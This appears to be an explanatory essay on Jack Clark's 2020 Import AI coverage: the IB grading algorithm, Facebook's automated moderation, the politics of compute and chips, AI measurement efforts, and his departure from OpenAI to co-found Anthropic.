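Clark argued that the IB was applying an untested model to a large population, and that the results would greatly affect the students' lives. He also wrote that the IB had no plan to prevent the model from learning to discriminate by gender or race. A teenager who thought a grade was wrong, he added, would have to live with the decision of an "opaque algorithm". He noted that the harm had already begun, citing a British teacher who had told the *Financial Times* of "really appalling injustices".

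In its defence, the IB said it had combined coursework marked by its own examiners, teachers' predicted grades, and each school's past record. Clark mentioned only the students' earlier work and gave no evidence for his claim about discrimination. The use of school records would have given him a stronger argument, since a good student at a school with a poor record could lose marks because of earlier pupils' results, even if the formula did not include gender or race.

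In August, after protests from students and schools, the IB revised its method, raising many grades and lowering none. This supports Clark's complaint about testing, since the IB changed the method only after students had received their results. The harm came from a weak system, but its weakness would not have shown up in the overall figures, because a formula can produce a believable spread of grades across a year group and still be badly wrong about an individual student.

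### Facebook's automated filter

Facebook had also shifted more of its employees' and contractors' work to software during the pandemic. In issue 224, Clark reported on an open letter from more than 200 content moderators to Facebook and the contractors Covalen and Accenture. The advocacy group Foxglove published the letter.

The moderators wrote that Facebook had begun "a massive live experiment in heavily automated content moderation" without telling the public. Managers had told them that some kinds of material, such as graphic violence and child abuse, should no longer appear in their review software. The moderators said the filter removed important speech and left up dangerous posts, including some about self-harm. Making a filter stricter or looser usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so Facebook needed a better system or more people to reduce both.

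Clark's headline was about harm to the contractors, but the passage he quoted mostly describes harm to users. He expected AI to be able to judge subtle questions of violence or racism eventually, but wrote that the technology was still in its "Wright Brothers" phase and that people and machines would have to work together for now.

Clark was much gentler with Facebook than he had been with the IB four months earlier. According to the moderators, Facebook had also tried an unready system on a very large population, and had done so in secret, but Clark did not comment on the secrecy.

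Facebook replied that most of its 15,000 reviewers were working from home and that it had gone beyond official health guidance in its offices. This addressed the moderators' complaints about safety at work but not their account of the filter. Figures Facebook had published in August supported the moderators on one point, showing that it acted on less suicide and self-injury material that spring, when it had fewer people available to review posts.

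## Scaling as a policy question: computing power, measurement and Clark's departure

Throughout 2020 Clark also wrote about who owned the computers behind systems like GPT-3 and Facebook's filter. He never set out his case in one place, but a regular reader could have pieced it together.

### Chips and oil

In his January essay on chiplomacy, Clark compared chips with oil. He drew on *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, in which governments use companies to seize resources abroad and some oil companies grow powerful enough to steer governments. Clark saw similar tensions over chips. The US government was pressing the Netherlands to stop the Dutch manufacturer ASML from selling China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, was moving from Delaware to Switzerland to work more easily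 with engineers from several countries.

Clark wrote that China and the West already had separate software and cloud services but still shared chips and the machines that make them. He expected the two sides' methods to diverge in about twenty years if American pressure led China to invent its own manufacturing technology.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. A country that loses its oil supply soon runs short, but one cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for years. It falls behind gradually as better chips become available elsewhere, which gives it time to build its own chip industry.

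In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, extending the pressure Clark had described over chip-making machines.

### Compute and market power

Clark thought compute could also shift the balance between companies, because they could use it to make training data. Two weeks after describing Duke University's artificial aerial photographs, Clark wrote an essay for issue 183 on the economics of making data this way. To do so, a developer randomly varies the textures and physics of a simulated world, trains a system in many versions of it, and then uses the system in the real world. OpenAI had trained a robot hand with this method. Clark wanted to know which tasks a system could learn entirely in simulation and which would still need real data, because that would determine the cost of training AI for each use.

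He applied this to competition in June. Researchers from Uber, the University of Toronto and MIT had built a simulator for lidar, the laser scanning that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. It used real scans to create realistic streets and the moving objects in them. With simulated scenes and about 10% of the real data, the researchers came within 1% of the score they got with all of it. In issue 202 Clark wrote that large companies might benefit most, since they can train models on the data they collect and also use it to generate more. He compared them to a farmer who eats a crop, clones it and eats the clones too.

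His examples only partly support this. Uber needed cars fitted with sensors before it could simulate anything, and few rivals had them. But the Duke researchers worked at a university and used existing software. For a developer with no data, renting computers may be the cheapest way to start. Simulation favours large firms mainly when the simulator depends on data that only they can collect.

Google offered a stronger example in October with Menger, software that trains systems by trial and error across many machines. With 512 processor cores, Menger cut the training time for a chip-design task from 8.6 hours to one hour. In issue 219, Clark predicted that Google would use such systems to design more efficient computers, then train the next systems on those computers.

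In one experiment on this scale, Tencent, the Chinese internet company, trained a system to play Honor of Kings, a team game, with any of 40 characters. Because the number of possible match-ups is enormous, Tencent first split the characters into groups and trained separate models on them. It then used those models as teachers for a single student model, and trained the student further on new combinations. During one week in May 2020, the system played 642,047 matches against top-ranked players and won 97.7% of them.

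Tencent's training cluster had 250,000 processor cores and 2,000 NVIDIA graphics chips. In issue 225 Clark compared this with the roughly 150,000 processors and 3,000 graphics chips used for projects such as OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2. Few universities could have assembled hardware on either scale. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was also relying on an American company's chips, which fits Clark's chiplomacy essay, though he did not make the connection.

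The political economist Nick Srnicek developed the point about monopoly more fully in *Data, Compute, Labour* (2020), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute. He argued that policymakers were paying too much attention to data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had spent $73.5 billion on capital equipment in 2019. A company with more compute can run more experiments and retrain its models sooner, which attracts more users. It also attracts skilled researchers, whose salaries smaller firms can't match. If governments forced companies to share data, Srnicek wrote, the largest companies would get more of it for free, while everyone else would still train their models on Amazon's servers.

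Srnicek credited Import AI with much of the inspiration for his essay and took his figure for the growth of compute from OpenAI, so his agreement with Clark isn't independent confirmation. But Clark's items on simulation strengthen Srnicek's case, because if a company can use compute to produce data, sharing data does even less to help its rivals.

Falling costs weaken both men's arguments. Once one company has shown what a large model can do, others may find a cheaper way to do some of it. The Munich researchers did this when they beat GPT-3 on a set of language tests with a far smaller model.

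Srnicek had accepted that improvements might eventually reach smaller firms, but he expected the largest companies to have moved on by then. He quoted an investor who said a very big computer was "kind of like a time warp" because it could do things that would not be economical for perhaps another decade. Clark's Tencent item similarly likened large clusters to telescopes that show what people will one day train at home. Even a head start of much less than a decade could be enough to win customers.

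### Public money for large models

If companies led because of their compute, governments could pay for compute too. In January, Clark raised the idea of publicly funded models, giving the example of a multilingual model that would help a government understand people's common questions about its services.

In April, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gave a different reason for public spending. It recommended that government funding bodies substantially increase funding for academics' compute so that academics could check companies' claims. Clark was one of the paper's 59 authors, though only the five lead authors necessarily endorsed everything in it.

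Academics with no financial stake in a product are well placed to test it, but they can't rebuild a system that needs thousands of chips. With enough compute, they could train open alternatives, check how much compute a company had really used, or run automated searches for hidden faults. Brundage's group suggested that governments buy computing time in bulk or build their own facilities, because donations from industry could end if a company's fortunes changed. The group acknowledged that public money spent on computing would be unavailable for other purposes.

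The group also thought academics with their own copy of a model might find faults that they would miss when testing it remotely. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, which gave outsiders only remote access to GPT-3 two months later.

In issue 202, Van der Merwe reported that GAIA-X, a European cloud project led by France and Germany, would start with a budget of €1.5 million a year. By comparison, Amazon's cloud business had operating expenses of $26 billion in 2019.

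Clark (2020), in *Import AI 228*, listed the AI provisions in December's annual US defence bill. They included a task force to plan a "National Research Cloud" of shared compute for academics, and research by the Department of Energy into large-scale AI training. After Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the bill, Clark (2021), in *Import AI 230*, wrote that the government was "finally getting serious" about AI. However, the task force would only plan the cloud, and the bill left open Clark's question of whether a government would build a large model for public use.

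### Who would set the rules

Clark also followed the troubles of the Partnership on AI, a US-based organisation where companies, academics and campaigners discuss the ethics of AI. Baidu left it in June for unclear reasons. Some people suggested money was the reason, which puzzled Clark because the fees were fairly small and Baidu had made almost $1 billion in 2019. He saw the departure as part of a wider separation between China and the West, which already had different internet companies and were starting to develop separate hardware. He asked where such discussions could take place if Chinese companies stopped attending shared forums as well.

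Access Now, a civil society group, left the Partnership in October, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Clark thought many of those companies treated the Partnership as an extension of their public relations. He doubted that a single organisation could overcome the difference in power between its members, and regretted the lack of "informed and effective regulators".

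The previous week, Clark had imagined a regulator in "The Intelligence Accords and The Enforcement of Them", the "Tech Tales" story in issue 218. In Chicago in 2032, the regulator monitors a trader's data centre for 30 days, looking for machines above a legal threshold of sentience. It finds four, all well below the threshold, but machines that limited could not explain the success of the business. An inspector explains that their maker had distilled them from a more powerful system, which means it had trained them to imitate that system. When the machines work together, they sometimes cross the threshold, so the regulator takes one away.

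Brundage's group had suggested a far more modest step, a trial in which at least one laboratory would account in detail for the compute used in a project. With reliable figures, an auditor could notice that a company had much more computing power than it had reported using, and ask what the rest was for. Clark's fictional regulator had a harder problem, because its tests of individual machines could not detect what the machines did as a group.

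### Measuring AI

A supercomputer's measured speed depended on the precision of the arithmetic used to test it. In November, Japan's Fugaku led the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, with a peak of 537 petaflops, or 537 thousand trillion operations a second. The ranking used 64-bit numbers, but AI systems can often work with less precise 16-bit ones. On a test that mostly used 16-bit arithmetic, Fugaku reached 2,000 petaflops. In issue 224, Clark predicted that such rankings would become more important if progress depended largely on how many computers people could "throw at a problem".

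The AI Index, which Clark co-chaired, collected a much wider range of measurements. Its December 2019 report included data on jobs, investment, university courses, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. To gauge public awareness, the team counted mentions of AI by central banks, parliaments and companies. The project published its next report in March 2021, so none appeared in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. The 2021 edition had chapters on research, technical performance, the economy, education, ethics, diversity and policy. The team called its diversity data "neither comprehensive nor conclusive" because little data was publicly available.

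Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, explained why this work was difficult. Their September paper summarised a workshop that the AI Index had held at Stanford in October 2019, with more than 150 experts. They identified six problems:

- defining AI, which affects what counts as AI research, investment or employment
- measuring technical progress, when researchers can tune a system to one test and overstate its abilities
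- using publication data to compare countries, institutions and groups of researchers
- measuring economic effects, especially on jobs and inequality
- measuring effects on society, including human rights and sustainable development
- assessing the risks of systems already in use, such as surveillance tools and deepfake videos

Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, told the workshop that researchers can't wait ten years to find out whether a programme raised people's earnings. They need short-term measures that predict the long-term result, but a badly chosen measure can improve while the real outcome gets worse. Christopher Potts pointed out that comparisons with people often underestimate human performance, and that systems with high scores can fail on slightly adversarial examples.

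The AI Index was also in an awkward position, because its sponsors included Google and OpenAI, companies in the field it measured.

SuperGLUE, the set of language tests on which the Munich model had beaten GPT-3, shows how quickly a test can become too easy for AI systems. Its creators launched it in early 2019, after systems had become too good at its predecessor. By the end of 2020 Google led with a score of 90, just above the human baseline of 89.8. In issue 230 Clark asked how to interpret further progress once systems had reached the top of a test, and called for harder tests grouped into suites.

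The OECD launched a network of AI experts in February 2020, and Clark co-chaired the network's working group on classifying AI systems. The classification was meant to give governments a common way to describe a system before they decided on a policy for it. By June 2021, the draft that the OECD (2021) put out for consultation had 20 core criteria in four categories: context, data, model and task. One worked example was a credit-scoring system, which performs a critical function, uses personal data, affects consumers who can't opt out and has little autonomy.

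The consultation drew more than 850 comments and survey responses. The OECD (2022) published the final framework in February 2022, with a fifth category for effects on people and the planet. According to a presentation by the OECD (2022), the framework is meant mainly for specific applications and less for generic AI systems. It therefore suits a credit-scoring program better than it suits GPT-3, which customers used for many purposes. The core criteria in the 2021 draft also did not include the amount of compute used to train a model, although Clark had spent much of 2020 writing about its importance.

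The OECD took up compute separately and had a task force on it by June 2021. Clark's OECD profile lists him as a co-founder of Anthropic in a later expert group on compute, so he held that role after leaving OpenAI.

### Leaving OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom the announcement did not name, were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Sam Altman wished them well. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

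Commenters in the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* said that Clark and OpenAI researcher Chris Olah had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. The commenters also listed Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Sam McCandlish, who is listed second on the scaling laws paper, as leaving. Some people who left around that time didn't join Amodei, such as Jacob Jackson, who went to work on his own project.

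Clark announced in a short notice in issue 230, on 4 January 2021, that he had left OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues". He gave no other reason for leaving and wrote that it would be a while before he had much to say about the new work. He planned to continue his policy work and his research on assessing AI, and to keep writing the newsletter, which had "always been a personal project".

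Amodei later said, in an interview reported by The Decoder, that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leadership, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but others at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He gave these accounts later, as the head of a rival company, and they differ sharply from the friendly statements of December 2020. They don't explain Clark's decision to leave.

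The new company, Anthropic, launched in 2021. Clark was one of its seven co-founders, according to Entrepreneur.
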